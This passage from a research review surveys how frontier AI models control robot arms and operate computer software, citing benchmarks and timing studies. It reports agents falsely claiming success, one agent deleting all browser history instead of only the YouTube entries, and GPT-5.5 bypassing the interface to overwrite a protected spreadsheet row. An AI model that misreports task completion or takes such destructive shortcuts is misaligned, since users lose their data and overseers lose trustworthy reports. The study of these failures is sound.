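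After 33 attempts, Astra's two-handed "Twinkle Twinkle" scored 0.902, slightly above the 0.886 scored by a reference performance from reinforcement learning. A 117-note excerpt from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle Twinkle" program carried over only partly to another key, scoring 0.683 when Zhang and colleagues moved the tune up two semitones and left the program unchanged. Astra could therefore produce fast motor control by writing code, at least in simulation, but it needed repeated attempts.

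### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment that separates setting up a robot from controlling it well. In August 2025, two teams of employees without robotics expertise tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. The model could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated much of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. The tasks were programming work, such as connecting to the robot's sensors. Opus 4.7 quickly found a suitable method, while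 the people had struggled to choose between several. Knowledge from text should help with such work, since people write down how to use software and hardware interfaces.

Opus 4.7 did worse at fetching the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but it controlled the ball poorly and did not succeed. Human participants with a hand controller and some practice had nudged the ball back gently. They noticed when it went off course, worked out how that related to their last command and adjusted the next one.

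The people who tried to write a program for fetching the ball also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. The experiment therefore shows that steering the robot by hand was easier than programming the same behaviour, but it does not show that people were better than Claude at programming it. Ilie and colleagues expect current Claude models could succeed with more time and supporting software. They also note that no task tested low-level control, such as developing a policy for the robot's motors.

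### Direct control in simulation

As recently as July 2026, direct control looked weak. Zhang and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which frontier models fully completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of episodes on 40 simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 episodes of each. At every turn, Astra received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and how far its last movement had missed its target. It also had a written description of the task and the scoring, and could issue up to 100 commands per episode.

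Astra's average success rate was 22.5 per cent. This was higher than that of any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard at the time. GPT-5.5 used the same interface and averaged 0.9 per cent, so the surrounding software alone cannot explain Astra's result. The average combines very different results, as these success rates show:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot model overall | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | GPT-5.5 |
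|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 0.9% |

Astra solved an equation by arranging objects in 40 per cent of episodes, while every robot model failed. It never managed to insert tubes, which the best robot model did in 59 per cent of episodes. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never finished, while one robot model succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. But Astra scored higher than the four leading robot models at folding clothes.

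The robot models did not receive the written task descriptions, which may have given Astra an advantage. Newer robot models have also appeared, and Ge and colleagues quote leaderboard figures for their five tasks in which the best robot model averaged 58.1 per cent and Astra 34.4. But they report that Astra kept 87 per cent of its success when the layout of the objects changed, while robot models typically kept 12 to 16 per cent. Astra's broad training seems to help most when a scene is unfamiliar.

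Astra did worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it one successful example of the same task with the objects in different places. Its success rate was 22.9 per cent without an example, 17.9 per cent with pictures and gripper positions from the example, and 12.9 per cent with a written account. On 15 tasks that Astra had never completed in the matching episodes, the written account produced no successes in 150 episodes and the pictures produced two. These results are consistent with Astra lacking precision rather than information about how to do the task, but it may also have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene. Several examples, or one from the same scene, might have worked better.

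Astra sometimes corrected itself after seeing the results of its own movements. Zhang and colleagues chose eight scenes in which it could pick up an object and reversed the sign of every coordinate in its commands. It still succeeded in four. In one of these, it wrote after a few commands that it had forwards and backwards the wrong way round. This was far quicker than Sandlin's adjustment to his reversed bicycle, but Sandlin had to react before the bicycle fell over. The description of Astra's controls also included the reversed limits, which may have given it a clue.

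### Direct control of physical arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. One of the 33 trials they kept was a complete success. They treat these trials as a selected sample that cannot establish how reliable Astra is on real hardware.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on real robot arms. The researchers gave nine models six tasks, including stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and capping a pen. Each configuration had 20 trials per task and 40 actions per trial. Complete successes were fairly rare, so the researchers gave credit for partial progress. Getting the first of three objects into the safe, for example, earned 25 per cent. Astra graded the trials from video. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest mean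 score, 48.4 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. That score includes partial credit, so it does not mean that Argon completed almost half of its trials.

Leet and colleagues found that the models could usually identify the next step and how to recover when an action failed. They rarely got stuck before they finished, ran out of actions or did something irreversible, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. But the gripper closed on nothing in roughly a third of grasp attempts by Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in about 60 per cent of those by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

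Stacking bowls also took some practical judgement. The bowls were wider than the gripper could open, and every model recognised that it had to pinch the side. But the sides were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether or not the gripper held a bowl. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl. Weaker models often misread the sensor and wasted actions trying to grip a bowl they already held. All five stronger models completed the task in at least 70 per cent of their trials, while none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25 per cent.

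Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. This estimate is based on only a handful of record-setting models, and the trend cannot continue for long because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. Leet and colleagues also expect a larger action budget to raise completion rates on most of the tasks. They describe another study, by Jia and colleagues, in which Astra could command real robot arms and write programs for them. It succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials in seven of eight task configurations, but the trials took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

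### Judging one action at a time

A success rate does not show where an attempt went wrong. Du and colleagues therefore had Astra write a short intent with each command, such as closing the gripper around a purple block, so that they could judge each action against that intent. They collected new episodes on seven benchmarks and used published records from five more, including RoboDojo. Writing intents did not seem to affect performance, as Astra completed 42 of 76 matched tasks both with and without them.

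Astra was also the critic. For each action, it received the task, the intent and pictures from before and after the movement. It then assessed whether the action had achieved its intent and, if not, classified the failure.

Astra had at least one failed action in 49.8 per cent of its successful episodes. It succeeded in 75.1 per cent of episodes without a failed action, 40.3 per cent of those with one or two, and 13.3 per cent of those with more. It recovered from 57.7 per cent of its failures, usually within ten further actions. After a missed grasp, a new attempt counted as a recovery only if the object visibly rose with the gripper. Achieving the same result another way also counted, as when Astra could not grasp a ball inside a cup and instead lifted the cup with the ball in it.

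These results show that Astra can do more than carry out a fixed plan, but a recovery could count even if the episode later failed. The overall figures also come mainly from RoboDojo, which supplied 9,923 of the 12,163 failed actions. Recovery rates on individual benchmarks ranged from 17 to 100 per cent.

The chance of recovery depended on the type of failure:

| Type of failure | Share of failed actions | Recovered by the end of the episode |
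|---|---|---|
| Grasp: the gripper misses or loses the object | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Interference: an unintended collision or movement | 22.3% | 59.1% |
| Alignment: a held object or a contact misses its target | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Incomplete motion | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| Effect: a tool makes contact without the intended result | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Choice: the action contradicts the stated intent | 0.2% | 85.7% |

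Three in five failed grasps occurred as the gripper closed. Most often it pinched only the edge of the object, or closed beside or above it. In tasks with tight tolerances, such as fitting a connector into a socket, Astra usually held the object securely but could not line it up. Alignment errors accounted for 75 per cent of failures on one benchmark of this kind and 86 per cent on another. After 30 further actions, the share of alignment failures that Astra had recovered from barely changed.

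Du and colleagues also compared Astra with π0.5, a VLA, and InternW0-Δ, a robot model built on video prediction. None of the three had been trained for these tasks. Astra did substantially better than the other two. In another comparison across five sets of tasks, Astra completed every task that π0.5 completed, and others.

This is good evidence that Astra can do more than these robot models without preparation, but weak evidence that it would be the better choice for a real job, because people normally fine-tune a VLA before using it. The precision results on RoboDojo show how far ahead a specialised model can be. A fair test would also count the cost of preparing the VLA and of running Astra.

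### Whether only execution fails

These studies could suggest that frontier models choose the right action and fail only at carrying it out. Leet and colleagues observed that models usually chose a sensible next step, which supports this conclusion. The finding that only 0.2 per cent of Astra's failures were choice errors also seems, at first, to support it.

But Du and colleagues counted a choice error only when an action contradicted the intent that Astra had written. If a task requires key 3 and Astra writes that it will press key 3 but presses key 7, that is a choice error. If it writes that it will press key 7 and does so, the action counts as a success, even though the plan is wrong. The 0.2 per cent choice-error rate therefore means that Astra almost always acts on the object it has named, but it does not measure how often Astra names the wrong one.

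About a quarter of the episodes with no failed actions still ended in failure, so other things may also go wrong. Wrong plans could explain some of these failures, but so could running out of time or mistakes that the critic did not catch.

Using the same model as policy and critic is a further weakness, though Du and colleagues checked for it by comparing the critic's judgements with people's on 400 actions. The critic agreed with people on the outcome in 79 per cent of cases and on the type of failure in 81 per cent of the failed actions. Agreement rose above 90 per cent after people reviewed the disagreements and accepted many of the critic's answers, but seeing those answers may have influenced them. The critic does not seem to have been biased towards the model's own actions. It marked as successful 19 of the 264 actions that people had judged to be failures, compared with 75 for Claude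 Fable 5.2. The check covers the outcomes of actions and does not show whether Astra's intents suited the task.

"Execution" failures can also have several different causes. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra colour images without depth measurements, and its commands could not express some movements that need continuous contact. If a gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the cause may be poor depth perception, a limited interface or a poor understanding of how objects behave. Their results do not show which.

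In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), about 80 per cent of frontier models' failures came after the robot had touched the object. In one failed attempt to place a lid, the lid was 6 millimetres off centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees, but the task allowed only 2 millimetres and 4 degrees. This attempt looked almost the same on camera as a successful one. Three of the four models also pressed a button past the end of its travel, with forces of 70 to 138 newtons, because they received no force feedback.

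Some problems would remain even with better sensors. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), frontier models that commanded joints directly, without training for the task, succeeded 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that they have some knowledge of how joint movements work. But the movements they wrote were of similar size however long each was meant to last, so they seem to take little account of time when controlling joints.

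General-purpose models have more trouble controlling robots with more complicated bodies. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three frontier models failed every test task in RoboWorld, a benchmark of realistic physical work. On 25 easier tasks, they succeeded 18 to 35 per cent of the time with fixed-base arms, and less often with robots that had more degrees of freedom. Letting models command gripper positions partly hides this weakness, because inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles for them.

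Some failures also involve judgement. In almost a tenth of Astra's failed grasps, it kept lifting or carrying after losing the object. Leet and colleagues placed bottles so far from the robot that its arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them, which left few usable ways to grip. In 180 trials, the nine models stood one bottle upright in six and never managed two. The models may have been able to recognise an upright bottle, but they usually did not find a way to stand one up with this robot's arms.

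The tests also mostly gave the models as much time as they needed to choose each action. In RoboDojo, the scene appears to stand still between commands, because only movements use up the episode's time steps. On the real robot, the objects usually stayed where they were and the arms held their position. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long that an arm overheated from holding itself up. Astra's median time from an observation to its next action was 31.9 seconds across 74 tasks, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5. In RoboDojo, Astra scored 84 out of 100 at picking up a described object, but 4 at picking an object from a conveyor belt to match a picture. The four leading robot models scored 0 on that task.

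## Operating software through a screen

Many of the difficulties that frontier models have with robot arms disappear on a computer, because a mouse click takes no force and nothing slips. A *computer-use agent* is a model that operates ordinary software by taking in pictures of the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. It needs no body, and it can draw on the manuals, tutorials and forum answers that people have written for most common programs. Even so, several of the best general-purpose models were bad at clicking buttons in 2025, which suggests that the lack of a body is not the only obstacle.

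### What goes into a click

An AI agent can operate software through a screen, for example to delete only the YouTube entries from a browser's history. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) describes a common design that divides each step of such a task between two models. The first, a policy π(âₜ | o, a, L, M), takes the screenshots so far (o), the earlier actions (a), the instruction (L) and a tutorial, if there is one (M), and outputs an action in words (âₜ), such as "click the red button". The second, g(aₜ | âₜ, oₜ), uses those words and the current screenshot (oₜ) to produce a command that the computer can execute (aₜ), such as click(731, 244). Researchers call this *grounding*, which means finding the place on the screen that a described action refers to.

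After software sends the click to the operating system, something has to check the result. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the company H that uses a separate model for this. When the agent proposes to finish, the model examines the latest screenshots and has the agent continue if the task seems incomplete.

Text helps mainly with deciding what to do. A manual can include an instruction to tick the box beside an entry, but it can't give the box's position on a particular screen, which depends on the window size, the browser version and how far the user has scrolled. The click also has to be precise. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a box 16 pixels square covers about one part in 8,100 of the area, and a click misses if it lands more than 8 pixels to the left or right of the box's centre.

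The history task can go wrong in the decision itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OS-MAP*, recorded an agent deleting all of the history instead of only the YouTube entries. (This is not the team that collected the Chinese word ratings.)

Even when an agent decides correctly, grounding can fail. The agent may choose the box beside a YouTube video but output coordinates one row too low, selecting a recipe instead. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites the phone agent AppAgent as an example of a system that can identify the correct element and still narrowly miss it.

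Coordinates that are correct in a screenshot can also be wrong for the mouse. Some displays have two pixels in each direction for every unit the operating system uses to measure position. A button at pixel (1462, 488) of the screenshot is then at (731, 244) for the mouse, and an agent that sends the first pair clicks in the wrong place. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes this kind of mix-up as common. Agents also make up commands that don't exist, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it tried to open the file manager in Chen and colleagues' tests.

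Finally, the browser may ask the user to confirm the deletion. An agent that mistakes this question for the end of the job will report success although nothing has been deleted. Chen and colleagues found that agents often wrongly assumed their earlier actions had worked.

### Training on screens

The training data for grounding are pairs of descriptions and screen locations, such as "blue submit button" and that button's coordinates in a screenshot. A program can collect these pairs in bulk, without people labeling screenshots by hand, because a web page's code contains the text of its buttons and the browser can provide their positions. A program can't get the force needed to loosen a jar lid from a file in this way.

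Recorded human sessions, called demonstrations, also show the order of the actions, because they pair every screenshot with the click or keystroke the person made next. According to Chen and colleagues, an early collection called Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, and Android in the Wild, a collection for phones, has about 30,000 tasks. Nguyen and colleagues cite several later projects that turn existing tutorials and videos into training data, which reduces the need to record new sessions.

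People recording demonstrations rarely make the mistakes that an agent makes, so an agent trained on their recordings learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning in live software can supply that experience. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's model for operating software through a screen, describes isolated practice computers, reinforcement learning over many steps, and a cycle in which the model's own attempts provide data for further training.

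*SCALECUA* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to three smaller open models, using a method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then weights the attempt by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model shifts towards the actions in the successful attempts. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Practice therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do some of the time.

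Software suits this kind of practice because a program can often judge success by inspecting files and settings, and a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) can return to an earlier state. At every step of one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues saved the machine's state, tried each action the agent was considering, took a screenshot of the result and restored the machine. A practice desktop can also run the same programs that people use, whereas the simulator in which the jar robot practised only approximated the real hands.

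### Planning and pointing in 2025

OS-MAP separates pointing from planning better than most tests. Its 416 tasks cover 15 desktop applications and are divided into four levels. At level 1, the user specifies each step and the agent only carries it out. At level 2, the user states a goal and the agent plans the steps under predictable conditions. Level 3 adds unexpected changes, and at level 4 the agent coordinates larger jobs, often across several applications.

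| Success rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B, trained on screens | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B for grounding | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% |

The most informative comparison is between the two rows with GPT-4o. GPT-4o plans in both, but in the second a small specialised grounding model finds the places to click. This raised GPT-4o's success from 3 to 10 of the 25 tasks at level 1, and from 1.3 to 15.1 per cent at level 2, so many of its plans must already have been good enough. But the choice of grounding model mattered a great deal, as GPT-4o completed only one level 1 task with another one, Aguvis-7B.

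Chen and colleagues observed that the general models often made reasonable plans for simple tasks but grounded them poorly, and that models trained on screens grounded better. The scores don't show that the specialised models planned worse. UI-TARS-72B beat every general model at level 2, and Gemini led it by only one task at level 4. The level 2 result doesn't prove that UI-TARS planned better either, because those tasks also require clicking, and a model with an excellent plan fails if it can't hit the buttons.

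Another problem at level 1, besides poor grounding, was that general models often typed a web address or a command instead of navigating through the interface as instructed. About 15 per cent of failures across the benchmark involved poor instruction-following, such as output in the wrong format.

These results are now out of date. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks. Among small open models, those specialised for computer use no longer always outperform general ones. Lee and Choi (2026) found in *CANDID* that OpenCUA-7B, which was trained for computer use, succeeded in 27.2 per cent of OSWorld tasks, compared with 32.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model of similar size. This is most likely because developers now train general models on screens as well.

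### From two minutes to an hour and a half

OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has 369 tasks on real operating systems, and a program checks the result of each. The median task takes a person about two minutes. The maintainers of OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version, used more than 300 pieces of feedback to improve the tasks and the software that runs them, according to *OpenForgeRL* (2026).

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must read the rules, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, recover an employee's details from an earlier report and notice a new email that changes the claim. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so XLANG Lab, which led the project, reports both how many tasks an agent completed in full and how much partial credit it earned.

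Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, completing 20.6 per cent of the tasks and earning 54.8 per cent with partial credit, at a cost of about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 per cent and earned 49.5 per cent with partial credit. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for its newer GPT-6 Astra, but this figure includes partial credit, so the closer comparison is with Claude's 54.8 per cent, not its 20.6 per cent. Even that comparison is loose unless the two agents had the same tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent direct access to shell commands on these tasks, while the main official runs typically relied on the screen.

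XLANG Lab concluded that when agents failed, it was seldom because they could not click or write code. In an expenses task, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the claim without making sure every field was correct. In another, agents read an engineering drawing and built a support bracket in FreeCAD, a design program. The bracket looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

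Checking matters more as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it gets through 30 steps without an error 74 per cent of the time, but through 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0*, only about 4 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent and some do no harm, but an agent that works for this long has to find and fix its mistakes. The agents that the lab analysed spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on this.

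Perception still causes some of the failures. Only 11.1 per cent of the tasks that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour were also easy for the agents. The lab attributes much of this gap to things people do easily, such as checking an edited video by eye or closing a pop-up that moves.

### Unfamiliar programs and written help

An agent that has learned to find buttons in one program can often find them in another. Andreux and colleagues report that Surfer 2, without fine-tuning for any of the tests, scored 97.1 per cent on one set of website tasks, 87.1 per cent on phone tasks and 60.1 per cent on OSWorld. However, these results come from Surfer 2's developer, H, which had trained the agent's grounding model on screens, so the programs may not have been new to it.

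Specialised scientific software is a harder test. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded in 65.7 per cent of everyday OSWorld tasks but only 29.0 per cent of tasks in ScienceBoard, which uses scientific programs. The ScienceBoard tasks may simply be harder, and they have different time limits. But Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much a written tutorial with step-by-step instructions helped:

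| Model and test | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld | 34.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, OSWorld | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ScienceBoard | 14.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ScienceBoard | 29.0% | 44.2% |

Tutorials helped most with the scientific programs, which people have probably written less about. This suggests that much of what the models lacked was information about the software, and that they could carry out many of the steps once they had it. With robot arms, by contrast, a written account of a successful attempt lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate. The two cases involved different models and different written help, but the contrast fits Pavese's account of know-how, because the software agents could already click and type, while Astra often lacked precision with the arms.

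The tutorials were also better than most manuals. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote all the ScienceBoard tutorials and 69 per cent of the OSWorld ones. It could search the web and had a screenshot of each task's starting point, so it could name the actual files and menus. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a smaller model following a stronger model's plan. On 110 everyday tasks, Gemini's tutorials worked about as well as ones people had found online and tested.

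### Loops and false claims of success

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether agents fail because they can't predict what a click will do. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and the same model, prompted differently to act as a judge, chose one. In one condition, the judge also received real screenshots of what would happen over the next one to three steps, captured by saving and restoring the machine's state. These screenshots were about as accurate as any world model's predictions could be.

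Showing the agent future screenshots made almost no difference when it had a tutorial. Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded on 57.4 per cent of OSWorld tasks without them and 58.0 per cent with screenshots of the next three steps. Without a tutorial, seeing two steps ahead added about three percentage points. Among 2,116 failed attempts with future screenshots, the most common problem was misjudging whether the current screen already satisfied the task. Gemini sorted the failures, so the categories are approximate, and all the agents came from the Qwen family. Still, the result is strong evidence that a better world model would not have been enough for these agents, because they could not make good use of the future screenshots, which served as a nearly perfect one.

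Smaller agents that can run on a user's own hardware fail in a similar way. Lee and Choi tested three of them on 361 OSWorld tasks, and the main failures were repeating the same actions and declaring success too early. The two Qwen models repeated their previous action exactly in about 30 per cent of steps. One agent kept pressing the keys for "paste" although the clipboard was empty. OpenCUA-7B repeated itself less but falsely claimed success in about two-thirds of the tasks when it had up to 100 steps.

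Telling the agent about the problem in words did little. After being told it was stuck in a loop, Qwen3-VL-30B chose exactly the same action 61.5 per cent of the time. When a checker rejected its claim to have finished, it repeated the claim 73.4 per cent of the time. It often restated the advice and carried on as before.

But the model often had a better action available. When Lee and Choi asked for four possible actions during a loop, all four differed in 47.7 per cent of cases. With the empty clipboard, for example, one alternative was to type the web address directly. Their method, CANDID, changes how the system selects an action without changing the model. If the agent is in a loop, CANDID removes the repeated action and chooses from the rest. If the agent proposes to stop, CANDID samples four more actions and lets it stop only if all four are also to stop.

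This raised success by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the step limit. For OpenCUA-7B with 100 steps, false claims of success fell from about 241 tasks to 172, while tasks in which it ran out of steps rose from 19 to 65. The agent had become less likely to stop, but not much better at recognising a finished task.

### Changing the interface

Developers can also remove the need for pointing. Many programs provide *accessibility data*, which list each control's name, type, state and position so that tools such as screen readers can describe the controls to blind users. The data often include actions, such as "press", that other software can trigger, so an agent can press the "Delete" button without finding it in a screenshot. An agent that can run commands may not need the button at all. For example, browsers commonly keep their history in a database, so the agent could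 delete the YouTube entries with a short program.

Liu and colleagues built Tactile, a set of tools that gives agents this kind of access on a Mac. It uses accessibility data where possible, then text recognised on the screen, and falls back on the screen image if neither works. After each action that should change something, it checks the screen again. With Tactile, the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 41.1 to 50.0 per cent, so better access to the controls solved only part of the problem.

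Liu and colleagues also report improvements for four agents on a smaller set of 96 tasks, but those results are weaker evidence. For each task, they counted the best of three results, one without Tactile and two with it, and compared this with a single result without it. That method can only raise the score, even if the tools have no effect.

Frontier models often bypass the visible interface when they can. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, which let one program send commands to another. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the visible interface, at 37 per cent each. The agent in *OpenForgeRL* has a command line and a text editor, so it can change a file without opening the program people would use. A high score on a computer-use test is therefore weak evidence of skill at pointing unless the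 test rules out these methods. For this reason, Andreux and colleagues entered Surfer 2 in OSWorld's category for agents that use only the mouse and keyboard.

Bypassing the visible interface can also cause damage. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 used the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, though it missed one of the approvals. XLANG Lab found that, across 216 runs, these two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, and it warns that this could put users' privacy and security at risk.

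Andreux and colleagues point out that many programs have no programming interface, which leaves the screen as the only means of control. Accessibility data can be missing, out of date or wrong, and it often doesn't cover drawing areas, icon-only buttons or the timeline in a video editor, where the user has to drag the end of a clip to the right frame. A remote desktop may send the agent only a picture of another computer's screen. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Codex with Tactile succeeded in 55.3 per cent of tasks with useful accessibility data and 33.3 per cent of those where the data failed at important steps. Without Tactile, Codex also did worse on the second group, succeeding in 27.8 per cent of tasks compared with 45.2 per cent in the first.

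## Acting before the situation changes

In most of the tests described so far, the objects or windows stayed where they were while the model chose its next action. But a conveyor belt, a rolling beach ball or a web page that is still loading keeps changing while the model computes, so an action that was correct when the model chose it can be wrong by the time it takes effect.

### When a correct click misses

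Suppose an agent takes a screenshot of a balloon drifting across the screen, works out where its centre is and clicks there. The click arrives a time τ after the screenshot. If the balloon moves at speed v, its centre is by then a distance vτ from the click, so the click misses a balloon of radius r if

vτ > r

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested agents on a task like this, called Moving Balloon. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B hit the balloon in all 100 trials when it moved at 2 pixels a second, and in none at 4 pixels a second. The same model took 5.3 seconds to respond on another of the paper's tasks. If it took about as long here, the balloon moved 10.6 pixels before the agent responded in the slower trials and 21.2 in the faster ones, so its radius was probably between those two distances. Both speeds are slow, since even at 4 pixels a second a balloon takes eight minutes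 to cross a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

An agent can do better by aiming ahead of the balloon. If it estimates the speed as u and allows for its own delay, it misses only when the movement it failed to predict, |v − u|τ, is greater than r. Knowing how things move can therefore make up for slowness, but it doesn't help when a balloon jumps without warning.

### Four events and four failures

Chen and Wang divide a response into four events. The environment changes (E), an observation becomes available to the agent (O), the agent commits to a decision that it can no longer revise (D), and the application receives the action (A). Timing can spoil a response in four ways:

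| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Taking screenshots while the model is still computing |
| Stale | Newer evidence arrives before the agent commits, but the agent uses older evidence | Letting new evidence change an unfinished decision |
| Invalidated | The action is correct when the agent commits to it but wrong when the application receives it | Delivering the action faster, or predicting the change |
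| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Responding sooner |

The response time alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. In two runs of the Disappearing Notification task, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster could have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed fresher screenshots.

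These tasks belong to ChronotopeGym, a set of five that Chen and Wang built to study timing. In the other three, a login code expires, a banner pushes a button down the page, and a trading signal changes from buy to sell. The researchers ran the tasks under three conditions:

- In *Paused*, the task stands still while the model computes.
- In *Replay*, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counts.
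- In *Live*, an action counts only if it is right when the application receives it.

Comparing Paused with Replay shows whether a changing picture confuses the agent, and comparing Replay with Live shows how much performance it loses because the task changes before it acts.

One agent with separate planning and grounding models succeeded in 96 per cent of trials in Replay and 29 per cent in Live. It had the same evidence on the same schedule in both conditions, so misreading the screen or misunderstanding the task can't explain the drop. With Qwen3.8-27B, success on Disappearing Notification fell from 100 per cent in Replay to zero in Live, because the model took 5.3 seconds to respond and the deadline was four seconds. Success also fell from 100 per cent to zero on Moving Balloon and the trading task, although the agent met the deadline.

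Agents had to pass a check in Paused before they took part, which separates timing failures from ordinary incompetence. It also means the results don't show how often timing matters in everyday computer work. OSWorld scores don't show this either, because a late action doesn't in itself count as a failure, even though the programs keep running while an agent computes.

### Revising a click before it lands

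An agent that learns that the balloon has moved can keep its original click, run the model again on a new screenshot, or change only the coordinates of the click it was about to make. Chen and Wang compared all three with Qwen3.8-27B. The figures are successes in 100 trials:

| Task | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moving at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
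| Balloon moving at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moving at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon that jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code that changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Named balloon among others, 8 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Running the model again worked when the change happened once and then stopped. When a balloon moved steadily at 2 pixels a second, running the model again lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. The second run more than doubled the response time, so the balloon had longer to move away from its position in the new screenshot. Updating the click took about a thousandth of a second.

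In a stricter comparison, Chen and Wang kept the model call, the commitment time and the click's arrival time constant, and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At speeds of 4, 8 and 16 pixels a second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, and clicks based on the latest one always hit. The model and its response time were the same in both cases, so the failures on this task came from the agent's design, which relied on the first screenshot even though newer ones were available.

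The fix is narrow, however, because the component that updates the click is specific to the task. Somebody had to decide in advance that a balloon's position might change but the decision to click it would not. When the trading signal reversed, new coordinates did not help because the agent needed a different decision. The fix's effect also depended on the model. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model trained on screens, updating the click raised success from 0 to 69 per cent.

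Chen and Wang put these updates into a controller called Chronotope and compared it with Agent S3, an existing agent, using Qwen3.8-27B in both. With 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in 88 per cent. With 8 seconds, Chronotope still always succeeded and Agent S3 never did. With 1 second, both always failed. Chronotope's responses took 85.5 per cent less time, mostly because it had the model write much less. Agent S3 spent about half of its time generating text that checked the last step, analysed the screenshot and planned the next step. The comparison doesn't show that Chronotope is the better agent in general, because Agent S3 has no components designed for these five tasks, and the text it generates may be worth the wait in a task such as completing a long expenses claim.

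### Balancing a pole

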